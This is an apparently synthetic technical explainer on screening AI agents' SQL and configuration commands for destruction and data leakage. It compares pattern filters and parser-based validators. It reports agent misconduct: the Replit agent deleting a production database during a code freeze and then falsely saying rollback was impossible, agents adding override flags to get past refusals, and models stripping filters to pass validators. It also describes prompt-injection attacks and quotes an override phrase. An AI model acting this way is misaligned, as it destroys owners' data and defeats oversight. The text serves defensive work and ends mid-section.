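# Screening the SQL and configuration changes of AI agents for destruction and data leakage

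## How an agent's command reaches a database, and where it can be checked

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many of them write SQL, the language for querying and changing databases. They also edit configuration, meaning the settings, connection strings, keys and tool lists that determine where a program connects and what it may do. Agents often work with their owner's real credentials, so a bad command takes effect at once. It may be a destructive operation, which removes or overwrites data or structure that nobody can restore without a backup or a recovery feature. Or it may be exfiltration, which moves data to a place where someone not entitled to it can read it. A screen is a check that examines a proposed command before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

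In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Replit's service writes and hosts software from plain-language requests, and Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was nine days into the project and had declared a code freeze, which meant that nobody, including the agent, should change anything. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the standing instruction from the chat log as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

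The agent's command looked routine and contained no SQL. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) reports that the agent ran `npm run db:push` at 4:26 in the morning, after some queries had come back empty. Tianzhou works for Bytebase, which sells the sort of control he recommends, but TechIssuesToday also names that command from the chat log. The command starts a script that generates and runs the SQL needed to make the database match the schema, the description of tables and columns in the project's code. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma, which makes such tools, warns that push commands of this type delete any data that no longer fits the schema.

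Afterwards the agent wrote that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one on 19 July and it worked, according to a report from The Register preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025). The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", an explanation the press repeated widely. The model generated that text on request after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the command ran. The Stack adds that Lemkin published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence, and that "production" overstated the status of a new pet project. The deletion itself is not in dispute. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July, in a post that NDTV reproduces, that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

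It could do so because the app used one database for both development and production. The freeze was only an instruction in the model's input, and Tianzhou describes a rule in a prompt as a request that nothing enforces. Replit responded by restricting the agent's database connection. According to its documentation, the agent now cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach live data when the owner publishes the app, after a step that flags possible data loss and asks for approval. If the owner doesn't confirm at that step that a column was only renamed, the data in that column is lost.

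### The SQL, on one small table

A relational database keeps data in tables. Here is a shop's, under the name `orders`:

| id | customer | total | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abbott | 40 | paid |
| 2 | Brandt | 25 | open |
| 3 | Costa | 90 | open |

A read begins with SELECT and does not change the data. For example, `SELECT customer, total FROM orders WHERE status = 'open'` returns the rows for Brandt and Costa. The condition after WHERE selects the rows. Reads are still the usual first step of exfiltration, because the model receives the rows and the agent can then copy them anywhere it can write.

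INSERT adds rows, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 2` deletes Brandt's order. Without the WHERE clause, `DELETE FROM orders` is still valid SQL, but it deletes every row in the table. Similarly, an UPDATE meant to mark one order as "paid" marks every order as "paid" if its WHERE clause is missing.

Other statements act on structure. ALTER changes a table's design, for instance by removing the `total` column and every figure in it. TRUNCATE empties a table and takes no condition. DROP removes the table itself. GRANT is in a separate class because it gives an account new permissions without changing any orders, and the damage may come days later through another command.

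A transaction groups statements so that they take effect together or not at all. After BEGIN, a program can run `DELETE FROM orders`, see that it deleted three rows instead of the expected one, and issue ROLLBACK to restore them. COMMIT makes the change permanent. Many database clients commit each statement automatically by default, and some engines commit structure changes immediately, even inside a transaction. ROLLBACK undoes only the current transaction, whereas the rollback that rescued Lemkin restored an earlier saved state of the whole project. A session can also use a read-only transaction, in which the engine itself refuses statements that write.

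### From the prompt to the engine

Suppose a shop assistant types: "Brandt has changed his mind, delete his order." The model cannot touch the database. What it produces is a tool call, a structured request by which a language model asks software to act. A common format for these is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, and a program that offers tools to agents through it is an MCP server. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), includes a sample tool called `execute_sql` for a Google database. With the assistant's request filled in, the content of the call would be:

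```json
{ "name": "execute_sql",
  "arguments": {
    "region": "us-west1",
    "query": "DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Brandt'" } }
```

The tool's definition requires `query` to be a string and asks nothing more of it. A DROP would fit the form just as well.

The call can first be screened at the client, the program that hosts the model and talks to servers on its behalf. Under the specification, clients "should" show the user a tool's inputs before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, though other duties in the same document are a "must". The user knows what they asked for, information that later checks lack. But they have to read SQL repeatedly, and tired people approve unsafe actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, judge step-by-step approval impractical for an agent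 that answers questions from databases, because the requests multiply with every question, retry and query.

Clients can reduce that load by using annotations, which are labels on a tool such as `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. A client might skip the question for a read-only tool and require it for a destructive one. By default, a tool with no labels is treated as able to write and possibly destructive. But the labels are only hints and don't enforce anything, and a dishonest server can label a tool that deletes data as read-only (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Because the label applies to the tool rather than to each call, `execute_sql` also has the same label whether it runs a SELECT or a DROP.

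An organisation may place a gateway between client and server to inspect traffic. MCP lets a server mark arguments for the client to copy into the message headers, so that a gateway can act on them without opening the body. In the specification's example, the copied argument is `region`. A gateway that reads only headers would therefore have the region where Brandt's order is stored, but no information about what the command will do to it.

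The MCP server receives the complete SQL text, and the specification requires it to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Most screens for agents' SQL run in this server or just in front of it. The server has no protocol-level session, so if an agent sends BEGIN in one call and DELETE in the next, the server can link them only if it issues an identifier for the open transaction and the model includes that identifier in each later call.

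The statement then reaches the database driver, the library that opens the connection, logs in and sends the statement. The driver does little to evaluate the statement, but its settings matter because they determine which account it uses, whether the session starts read-only, and whether one call may hold several statements. Commands that bypass the MCP server also reach the database through a driver. A script like `db:push`, for example, opens its own connection with its own driver. In Lemkin's case, a screen on the agent's shell commands would have received three harmless-looking words. Tianzhou points out that a sandbox at the operating-system level would have registered only a network connection to the database's port.

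The command reaches the database engine last. *The Path of a Query*, an outline in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, describes a parser that checks the statement's syntax and then builds a query tree. An early PostgreSQL manual describes the later stages. A rewrite system applies rules stored in the database, for example turning a query on a view (a virtual table) into one on the real tables beneath it. A planner then chooses a method, and an executor runs it. The operation that finally runs can therefore differ from the text that arrived, and a screen placed before the engine has only the text to check.

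The engine also enforces permissions on every statement, however it arrived. This makes it a natural place to apply least privilege, the principle of giving an account only the permissions its task needs. An agent that only answers questions about orders can use an account limited to SELECT, so any DELETE it sends will fail regardless of the model's reasoning. But the engine can't compare a statement with the request the agent was given. If the account may delete orders and the model omits the WHERE condition, the engine will accept `DELETE FROM orders` as valid and authorised, even though it removes every order.

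Screening SQL can miss a deletion entirely. When an agent deleted PocketOS's data through its hosting provider, there was no SQL to inspect.

### Two ways to read a statement, two ways to be wrong

A text-matching screen searches a command for patterns, usually written as regular expressions, a compact notation for sets of strings. For example, the regular expression `\bDROP\b` finds DROP as a whole word. A screen can instead parse the statement, as the database engine does, and examine the syntax tree, which represents its operations, tables, conditions and functions. The tree for `DELETE FROM orders` has a delete operation, one table and no condition.

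Either kind of screen can use a denylist, which blocks only the forms it names, or an allowlist, which permits only the forms it names. A denylist whose only entry is DROP, ignoring case, would miss the harmful command `DELETE FROM orders`. It would also raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless search for orders whose status is "drop off". Allowlists tend to produce false alarms, because they refuse legitimate work that nobody foresaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that both kinds of list go out of date. Misses become much more likely when a command is obfuscated, meaning it is deliberately written so that its effect is hard to recognise from the text.

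### Who wants the harm

Sometimes a harmful command is a mistake. The agent misreads the situation, as on Lemkin's project, and chooses a command without working out what it will do. The agent does not disguise such a command, so even a crude screen has a fair chance of catching it, but the agent may then get past the screen. Madden describes tools whose refusal message names the flag that overrides the refusal, and an agent trying to make its run succeed adds that flag.

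Sometimes an outsider plants the instruction through prompt injection, which is text in data that a model obeys as an instruction. For example, a customer could write a sentence addressed to the shop's software in a delivery note, and it would stay in the table until an employee asked for a summary of the week's orders. In most of the attacks in *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an outsider supplies the poisoned data and an innocent user triggers it with an ordinary question. The Supabase demonstration worked the same way, with the injected text in a support ticket. The attacker chooses the command carefully and may word it to get past a screen.

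Sometimes the user is the attacker, or someone has taken over the user's account. (Some writers call this direct prompt injection; Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both the direct and indirect kinds.) The danger is greater when the agent logs in through a shared service account with more rights than the user has, which Wang and colleagues list among the particular weaknesses of these systems. They also warn that queries that are harmless on their own can together reveal restricted data. Suppose a user may see totals but not any single customer's spending. He asks for the sum of all orders and gets 155, then asks for the sum without Costa's orders and gets 65, so he learns that Costa spent 90. A screen that checks each statement separately would have passed both queries.

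### Why this is not SQL injection

Web developers have dealt with a similarly named problem, classical SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. The programmer writes a fixed query with a gap in it, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '…'`, and the website fills the gap with whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types SQL punctuation instead of a name can close the quotation early and add SQL that the engine then executes. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text to the engine separately, so that the engine treats the text as a value and never as an instruction.

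An agent's model writes the whole SQL statement instead of filling a gap in a fixed query. The statement arrives well-formed from an account with permission to send it, so the database engine has no inserted fragment to separate from the rest. The confusion of data with instructions happens earlier, inside the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this confusion may never go away, because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of one) from all the text so far, with no separate channel for instructions. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can use its powers by talking to it. Parameterised queries are still useful if the designer lets the model only choose among prepared queries and fill in values, as Beurer-Kellner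 and colleagues recommend, but the agent can then answer only the questions someone prepared for.

David C would therefore focus on deterministic safeguards, which contain no language model, to limit what the system can do. He is wary of denylists because an attacker can rephrase "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. But his warning is about the English that goes into the model, while a command screen checks the SQL that comes out. SQL has a published grammar and a modest number of verbs, so it should be far easier to screen than English, though a list of patterns may not be enough.

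## Matching text patterns in tool calls: the AEGIS filter and similar rule sets

Developers who publish screens for agents' SQL still often use a list of patterns, since it takes little work to write and milliseconds to run. AEGIS, an open-source firewall for tool calls, is a useful first example because its makers measured both its misses and its false alarms. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback makes the model request a harmless SELECT and, after a semicolon, a DROP of the audit log table. Monitoring tools that only record an agent's actions would log this after the table was gone.

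### From tool call to decision

AEGIS intercepts tool calls from inside the agent's program. One added line of code patches the libraries that the program uses to call its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the patched library sends the tool's name and arguments to a gateway and pauses the agent until the gateway responds. Yuan and colleagues exclude from their threat model any calls that take another route. SQL generated by a script such as Lemkin's `db:push` would take such a route.

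The gateway first collects the text in a tool call's arguments. The arguments can be nested, with lists inside objects inside other lists, so a checker that reads only the top level would miss a command placed further down. AEGIS descends up to 32 levels and collects up to 10,000 strings. If it has to stop early, it marks the call as suspicious. The call that deletes Brandt's order is shallow and yields two strings, `us-west1` and the DELETE statement.

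The gateway then compares every string with 22 patterns in seven categories. It classifies a call more by the content of its arguments than by the tool's name, so an innocent name does not exempt a call from the database rules. This is a sounder basis than the labels that MCP servers attach to their own tools. Only one pattern specifically targets exfiltration, and it requires more than 5 kilobytes of text going to an external address. The whole `orders` table is far smaller than that, and so is a database password, although a separate pattern covers eleven kinds of personal data and credentials.

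The policy check comes last. A policy is a rule written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for specifying what structured data may contain. An operator can have a language model draft one from a plain description. In the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues print, the gateway blocks any call that violates a policy. It holds a call for human review if the call violates no policy but the pattern scan rated it high-risk, and it allows all other calls. The reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reason for the alarm, and has five minutes to decide while the agent waits.

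### A DROP with nothing in front of it

The seven SQL patterns come from web security. They cover OR conditions, UNION (which joins the results of two queries), functions that make the database pause, hexadecimal-encoded text, the CONCAT function (which joins strings), and "stacked" queries, in which a second statement follows the first. These techniques are typical of classical SQL injection, but an agent's worst commands may use none of them. For example, neither `DROP TABLE orders` nor `DELETE FROM orders` matches anything on the list. In the paper's example, the gateway blocks a DROP, but the stated reason is that it was stacked behind a SELECT.

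A policy can still catch the plain form. Yuan and colleagues give a sample policy that rejects any query containing INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, DROP, ALTER, CREATE or TRUNCATE. In the demonstration log in AEGIS's *From git clone to first blocked tool call*, a bare `DROP TABLE users` triggers a default policy named `sql-injection`. Yuan's *I built an open-source firewall for AI agents* also lists DROP, DELETE and TRUNCATE in database tools among the things AEGIS catches without configuration. So a fresh installation probably stops a plain DROP, though the evidence is the makers' own description, and the rule that stops it is a list of keywords rather than the injection patterns in the paper. If the default really stops every DELETE, it also stops the shop assistant's legitimate request to delete Brandt's order.

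The printed sample policy has faults that are easy to overlook. JSON Schema patterns are case-sensitive, so the policy refuses `DROP TABLE orders` but accepts `drop table orders`, which is the same command to the database. The pattern also has no word boundaries, so the policy refuses `SELECT CREATED_AT FROM ORDERS`, which only reads order times, because the column name contains `CREATE`.

AEGIS now has a safeguard against such mistakes. According to AEGIS's *Write policy in seconds, not hours*, each policy comes with sample calls that it should block and others that it should allow, and the software rejects a policy that gets any of them wrong. This would expose the problem with lower-case letters if the samples included a lower-case call.

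### Ordinary SQL against published rules

Some other developers publish their patterns in full, so readers can work out by hand what they do. AgentShield's *Rules Reference* lists 39 rules for agents' tool calls, several of them for SQL. The guardrail package, which intercepts coding agents' commands, has a file of 45 rules for databases. Ractogateway has a component that answers questions from a database. If the developer has turned on the component's read-only option, it checks the model's SQL against a single list of forbidden words.

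The rules for a DELETE without a WHERE show how this kind of matching works:

```
AgentShield:  \bDELETE\s+FROM\s+\w+\s*$
guardrail:    \bDELETE\s+FROM\s+\w+\s*[;'")\s]*$
```

`\b` matches the edge of a word, `\s` a space or line break, `\w+` a run of letters, digits and underscores, and `$` the end of the text. A regular expression has no built-in way to express a missing condition, so both patterns instead look for a statement that ends right after the table's name. The square brackets in the guardrail pattern allow some closing punctuation between the name and the end of the text.

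The table below applies the published patterns to plain SQL in capitals. In PostgreSQL, a schema is also a named container for tables, so `shop.orders` is another way to write `orders` if the table is in the `shop` schema.

| Statement | Effect | AgentShield | guardrail | ractogateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `DROP TABLE orders` | removes the table | stops | stops | stops |
| `DELETE FROM orders` | deletes every row | stops | stops | stops |
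| `DELETE FROM orders;` | deletes every row | passes | stops | stops |
| `DELETE FROM shop.orders` | deletes every row | passes | passes | stops |
| `TRUNCATE orders` | empties the table | passes | stops | stops |
| `ALTER TABLE orders DROP total` | removes a column | stops | passes | stops |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 2` | deletes Brandt's order | passes | passes | stops |
| `SELECT REPLACE(status, 'open', 'unpaid') FROM orders` | reads only | passes | passes | stops |

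These statements are all ordinary SQL. The DELETE rule in AgentShield misses a statement with a trailing semicolon because the rule matches only if the text ends at the table's name. Both DELETE rules miss `shop.orders` because `\w+` does not match a dot. The other two misses come from optional words. PostgreSQL accepts TRUNCATE with or without TABLE after it, but the rule in AgentShield requires TABLE. PostgreSQL also accepts ALTER TABLE … DROP with or without COLUMN, but the rule in guardrail requires COLUMN. Someone trying to disguise a command would have many more forms to choose from.

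Each rule in guardrail has two tests, one with a command it must block and one with a command it must allow. For the DELETE rule, these are `DELETE FROM users` and `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 5`. The rule passes both tests but misses DELETE statements where the table name contains a dot, because nobody wrote a test for that case.

A WHERE clause is also weak evidence that a deletion is limited. The largest order in the shop's table is 90, so `DELETE FROM orders WHERE total < 100` deletes every row, and neither DELETE pattern would match it. A screen cannot determine how many rows a condition covers from the command's text alone. It needs the data or an estimate from the database.

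The package guardrail partly makes up for its gaps with broader rules. If the agent runs its SQL through `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line program, a separate rule blocks any command containing the word DROP, including the ALTER statement in the table. The rule also blocks the harmless search for orders with the status "drop off", because its pattern ignores quotation marks.

The list in ractogateway takes that approach to every statement, refusing any query that contains one of fourteen words anywhere, in capitals or small letters. REPLACE belongs on the list because a MySQL statement that begins with it can overwrite rows. But the list also blocks queries that use the common REPLACE function, which substitutes one piece of text for another in the results and leaves the table unchanged. CALL is on the list because it runs stored procedures, so a search for orders with the status "call back"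 fails too. No word on the list covers a SELECT with an INTO clause, which creates a new table in PostgreSQL and SQL Server.

Refusing every DELETE makes sense for an agent that should only read, as do agsec's default policies, which block every DELETE FROM, UPDATE SET and INSERT INTO along with the structural commands. For such an agent, though, an account limited to SELECT gives firmer protection and handles REPLACE correctly. An agent that has to change orders needs a finer distinction between statements, which the narrower patterns are meant to provide but often get wrong.

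Rules borrowed from web security also cause false alarms. Two rules in AgentShield deny any query that contains UNION SELECT or a double dash, which begins a comment in SQL. Either would be suspicious in a web form, but an agent that writes whole queries has legitimate uses for both, such as listing this year's and last year's customers together or explaining a condition in a comment. The *data access* rule pack has a different problem: it misses some destructive queries. It searches for fixed strings, and its entry for DROP TABLE begins with a space, so it matches the statement in the stacked example but misses one that opens the query.

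The guardrail package blocks Prisma's `db push`, the same type of command as the one Lemkin's agent ran, only when it includes a flag that wipes the database first. One of the package's tests checks that the rule allows plain `prisma db push`, although Madden's warning about lost data applies to that command too.

### What 48 out of 48 can show

Yuan and colleagues took 48 attacks from earlier agent benchmarks and from the catalogue of OWASP, a software security foundation. AEGIS blocked all of them before they ran. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds (a label inside the paper's chart gives 8.1) and delayed 1% of calls by more than 23 milliseconds. Language models commonly take one to thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay.

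| Category | Patterns | Attacks, all blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 7 | 11 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 11 |
| Shell injection | 4 | 8 |
| Path traversal (file paths that climb out of a folder) | 4 | 7 |
| Sensitive files | 2 | 6 |
| Deeply nested arguments | none, the extraction step handles them | 3 |
| Data exfiltration | 1 | 2 |
| Personal data and credentials | 1 | none |

The result does show that the gateway can receive a call, find the text in it, recognise the forms it has patterns for and answer in time. The nested attacks are the most informative of the set. AEGIS found payloads 9 and 20 levels down, and it treated one at level 50, deeper than it can search, as suspicious.

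The figure is much weaker as an estimate of how many attacks AEGIS would miss in use. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of everything an attacker might send, a screen that misses 6% of attacks would still catch all 48 about one time in twenty. A miss rate of up to 6% therefore can't be ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 24% for the 11 SQL attacks alone and 78% for the two exfiltration attacks.

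The sample was also not random, because the people who wrote the patterns chose the attacks, and they took them from the well-known techniques that such patterns are usually written to catch. An attacker who reads the open-source rules can choose a technique they don't cover. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. The SQL category also doesn't address accidents, such as when an agent sends a well-formed `DELETE FROM orders` because it has misunderstood its task.

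The effect of the choice of attacks is easier to see with xaidr, a rule-based sensor whose makers publish their test commands. The test set contains 281 attacks, all of them shell commands rather than SQL. The makers set aside 95 because the same commands also have legitimate uses. For example, Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, has a command that deletes everything it has built. Companies run it on a schedule to clear away test systems, and the text is identical when an attacker runs it. Xaidr catches 167 of the remaining 186 attacks, or 90%. It blocks 165 of the full 281 outright, or 59%. The makers reasonably reject the lower number as a detection rate, and they warn that the higher one makes xaidr look better than it is. They give a reason for each exclusion, so readers can recalculate the rate themselves. The AEGIS paper gives only totals by category and a few examples.

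The design has also changed since the published results were produced. AEGIS's *Five minutes to your first protected call* describes a machine-learning layer after the rules, followed by an optional language model as judge.

### False alarms when real hazards are rare

For the other half of the evaluation, Yuan and colleagues sent AEGIS 500 harmless calls, including SELECT queries, file reads and requests to other services. It falsely flagged six (1.2%), all of them ordinary SQL queries with OR in the condition. Injection attacks also use OR, typically to add a condition that is always true, so a harmless query for orders that are either open or worth more than 50 can trigger the filter.

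The false-alarm rate is likely to be higher for an agent that works mainly with databases. The paper does not give the number of SQL queries among the 500 calls, but if they made up a quarter, AEGIS stopped 6 of 125, or nearly 5%. The kinds of call the paper names don't include harmless deletions and updates, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms from a policy that forbids DELETE.

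Even 1.2% is a lot when dangerous calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 harmless calls and 5 dangerous ones in a month, and the screen catches all 5. The number of dangerous calls is an assumption, and a high one for most months.

- False alarms: 10,000 × 0.012 = 120
- Real alarms: 5
- Share of alarms that are real: 5 ÷ 125 = 4%

The reviewer would clear 24 harmless calls for every dangerous one. Most of the harmless calls would look alike, a SELECT with an OR in it, and a person who has approved twenty of those has good reason to approve the next without reading to the end. This can happen even if the filter catches every dangerous call. With 50 dangerous calls instead of 5, they would make up 50 of 170 alarms, or 29%.

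Stricter rules catch more attacks but also interrupt more ordinary work. In its makers' tests, the xaidr sensor halted 165 of 281 attacks and none of 38 ordinary operations. When a person had to approve every command in ten classes of serious impact, it halted 265 of the attacks and 5 of the ordinary operations. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary operations would produce about 1,300 approval requests. xaidr also flags text that only mentions a command. Of 89 harmless passages, most of which quoted shell commands as a runbook or incident report would, it flagged 50 and blocked one. An agent writing a report about a dropped table is likely to trigger the same sort of rule.

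The false alarms that Yuan and colleagues found have a single cause, so they should be easy to remove. Yuan and colleagues propose that operators set exceptions on the server for particular tools. It is unclear how that would work, because the content of the arguments takes precedence over server settings in their design. A better pattern would match only conditions that are always true and leave other uses of OR alone. Always-true conditions are also worth catching in an agent's SQL, because they can make a command meant to delete one order delete all of them. AEGIS's documentation also describes a running score for each policy, including the share of its alarms that were real, so that operators can see which policies to tighten or retire.

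Suppose the fix works and the same 500 calls now produce no alarms. By the reasoning used for the 48 attacks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, 10,000 calls would produce 60 false alarms, and the 5 real hazards would make up 8% of the alarms the reviewer sees. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.05%. Demonstrating that would take about 6,000 consecutive harmless calls without an alarm, twelve times as many as the AEGIS test contained.

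## Rewritten commands, and what a SQL parser recovers

Pattern lists go wrong on ordinary SQL because they match characters, whereas a database engine works from the syntax tree its parser builds. Many different strings can produce nearly the same tree. For example, the trees for `DELETE FROM orders;` and `delete from shop.orders` differ only in the schema field.

In either case, a screen that parses the statement finds:

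```
DELETE
├─ table: orders
└─ condition: (none)
```

In the parse tree, a missing WHERE clause is an empty field that a program can test directly. The tree also shows whether DROP is an operation or part of a quoted value, and whether REPLACE is a function or a statement. The word list in ractogateway cannot make these distinctions.

### Five gaps between text and effect

Some rewriting changes only a command's appearance, through capitals, line breaks, comments between words or quotation marks round a name. Screens usually handle this by normalising each statement into a standard form before comparing it. The normaliser has to know where a quoted value starts and stops, or it will delete part of a customer's name that looks like a comment. It also needs the engine's rules for names, since PostgreSQL treats `ORDERS` and `orders` as one table but `"Orders"`, in double quotes, as another.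 A normaliser that gets all this right already does most of what a parser does. sw-postgres-mcp, an MCP server for PostgreSQL, extracted table names from the text of queries, and its code had to be repaired several times to handle quoted and escaped names.

Normalisation can also remove values that determine what a command does. Readyset's screen reduces each query to a fingerprint without its values and looks it up in a registry of trusted queries. If the fingerprint matches, the screen applies the recorded decision before any analysis. This is fast and suits repeated reads, but `DELETE FROM orders WHERE total < 10` and `DELETE FROM orders WHERE total < 100` would have the same fingerprint, even though on the shop's table the first deletes nothing and the second deletes all three orders. Readyset's documentation warns that the product is not a hard security boundary against a determined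 adversary.

Statements built at run time leave a larger gap in screening. A database can join strings into a statement and execute it, so the screen receives only the strings and the instruction to join them. Parsing doesn't help much, because the parser treats the pieces as ordinary string values. The defender can block the constructs that run strings as SQL. postgres-mcp (2026), a separate project from the one above, blocks two by default: DO, which runs a block of procedural code, and PREPARE with its companion EXECUTE. The engine still checks the account's permissions on the finished statement, so least privilege limits what the statement can do even when the screen can't examine it.

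The SQL text may also be somewhere that isn't screened, such as a migration script, a stored function or a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when a row changes. Lemkin's `db:push` is one example, and another is a harmless-looking INSERT into a table whose trigger deletes rows from another table. Defenders can screen this SQL when someone stores it, and postgres-mcp blocks the creation of functions, triggers and rewrite rules unless the operator allows it. With a migration tool, defenders can have it print the SQL it has generated and screen that output instead of the shell command.

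A denylist can also fail because SQL has several verbs for one outcome. The shop can lose its order totals through DELETE, DROP, TRUNCATE, an ALTER that removes the column, or an UPDATE that sets every total to zero. MERGE can insert, update and delete within one statement, and COPY can write a table's rows to a file. ProxQL, a small validator for model-written SQL, has a "write-safe" mode that permits SELECT, INSERT and UPDATE. The project describes this set as free of destructive operations, which is wrong by the definition used here because an UPDATE with no condition overwrites every row. An allowlist of verbs is the better starting point, but each permitted verb needs its own conditions.

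Even a good parser will miss harm that is spread across several calls if it analyzes each statement alone. Two permitted sums together revealed what Costa had spent, and an agent can split a large deletion into a hundred small ones. To catch such cases, the screen needs to record what the same session has already read and deleted.

### One query through a validator

sql-guardrail is an open-source Python library that parses a statement and compares the tree with a policy. Suppose several shops now share the database, and each row in `orders` has an `account_id` for the shop that owns it. The shops are then the database's tenants, and an agent working for shop 7 must not read the others' orders. A policy for it might be:

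```yaml
read_only: true
tables:
  - name: orders
    allow_columns: [id, customer, total, status, account_id]
    require_predicate: {column: account_id, op: "=", value: "${tenant_id}"}
forbid: {select_star: true, always_true_predicates: true}
```

The agent proposes this query:

```sql
SELECT customer, total FROM orders
WHERE account_id = 7 AND status = 'open'
```

The parser turns it into a tree:

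```
SELECT
├─ columns: customer, total
├─ table: orders
└─ condition: AND
   ├─ account_id = 7
   └─ status = 'open'
```

The library accepts exactly one statement, because a harmful second statement could follow a harmless first. With `read_only` set, the statement must be a SELECT that contains no writes, takes no row locks and doesn't copy its result into a new table. The `orders` table is on the list of allowed tables, and the four columns the query uses, including two that appear only in its condition, are on the list for `orders`. A query for a `password_hash` column would fail here, and so would `SELECT *`, which selects every column without naming any. The operator can also require every function in a query to be on an allowlist, but this query calls no functions.

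Checking the tenant condition requires looking at its position in the tree, because the characters `account_id = 7` can appear in a query without limiting it to shop 7. If the agent had written OR in place of AND, the condition would sit under an OR, and the query would return all of shop 7's orders together with every other shop's open orders. *GROUND* (2026), a system that answers questions about car dealers' business data, requires the user's mandatory condition to be present and "un-widened". A query can also use one table twice under two temporary names, or aliases, and filter only one of them, so the policy in sql-guardrail requires the condition for every alias.

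The tenant number, 7 here, has to come from the logged-in session. If the model supplies the number itself, the query will still contain a correctly formed condition, but the agent can read any shop's data. The library cannot detect this, according to its documentation.

All of this happens without contacting the database. The result is a verdict and a list of reasons. The application must then run the exact string it submitted, and if it changes the query afterwards, even just to strip comments or tidy it, it must submit the new version too. Other designs change the query on purpose. The static analysis described in HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL* may add a row limit or remove a forbidden column so that the agent avoids a refusal, but the order of steps then matters. In postgres-mcp, the operator's own programs may modify a query before the protection rules run. The workflow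 for questions about road-crash data in *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) repeats its read-only check immediately before database access.

A model can use a validator's reasons for rejecting a query to write another version. GROUND returns its list of failures to the model and lets it revise the query up to three times. Atlas' *Query Validation and Safety Gates for Text-to-SQL Pipelines*, a survey of such systems, warns that a model may repair a query by removing the filter that caused the error. Every revision therefore needs the full set of checks. Even with those checks, each revision gives a harmful query another chance to pass. If a screen misses 5% of harmful versions and the misses are independent, at least one of four harmful versions will pass about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Atlas recommends telling the model about ordinary errors but not policy violations.

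When the parser produces no tree, the screen has no evidence about the statement and should refuse it. This causes false alarms whenever the parser lags behind the engine's syntax, but falling back on text patterns would let anyone get the weaker check by writing SQL that the parser rejects and the engine accepts. HeimdaLLM takes the strict approach and rejects any statement its grammar doesn't admit. A screen should also refuse a statement that parses but lacks information the screen needs. For example, sw-postgres-mcp has to identify the table a schema change affects, so it refuses a bare `DROP INDEX`, which doesn't name the index's table.

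### A DELETE under a query that begins with WITH

A PostgreSQL query can begin with WITH, which names intermediate results for the rest of the query to use. Most such queries are long reads, and agents that write reports have good reason to produce them. But PostgreSQL's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)* includes one that moves old rows from a product table to a log:

```sql
WITH moved_rows AS (DELETE FROM products WHERE … RETURNING *)
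INSERT INTO products_log SELECT * FROM moved_rows;
```

RETURNING makes the deletion hand back the rows it removed. The tree, with the condition summarised, is:

```
INSERT into products_log
├─ WITH moved_rows
│  └─ DELETE
│     ├─ table: products
│     ├─ condition: date in October 2010
│     └─ returns: all columns
└─ SELECT
   └─ from: moved_rows
```

The root operation is an INSERT, so a validator that checks only the root would allow this statement for an agent that may add rows but not delete them. In another example on the same manual page, the root is a SELECT and looks like a plain read, but an UPDATE beneath it raises every price by 5%. A row limit on the outer query would not restrict the update, because PostgreSQL completes a write inside WITH even if the outer query reads none of its output.

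SQLGuard, another validator, comes with a test of 46 harmful and 30 harmless statements. Checking how each statement begins and banning semicolons missed 13 of the harmful ones. Parsing the statements but checking only the root of the tree missed 12. Checking the whole tree missed none and raised no false alarms, and it took 0.11 milliseconds, against 0.04 for the root alone. As with AEGIS's 48 attacks, the validator's makers chose the test cases, so the perfect score is less informative than the difference between the two parsing methods.

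Atlas prints a minimal validator that compares only the type of the tree's root with a list of forbidden types, so it misses an UPDATE or DELETE lower down. The validator also collects every table name in the tree and rejects queries that contain unknown ones. This should make it reject harmless WITH queries, because it would mistake a temporary name such as `moved_rows` for an unauthorised table. GROUND resolves those temporary names and leaves them out.

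postgres-mcp walks the whole tree and also looks inside EXPLAIN, a command that asks for the engine's plan for a statement. With the ANALYZE option, EXPLAIN runs the statement in order to time it, so an "explained" DELETE really deletes. The list of verbs to look for grows as well. The older manual page allows SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE inside WITH. begriffs open source's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)*, a copy of the PostgreSQL 18 manual, adds MERGE. A rule that forbids three named writes inside WITH would have been complete for the older version and has a hole in the newer one, whereas a rule that permits only SELECT there needs no change.

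### What is not in the tree

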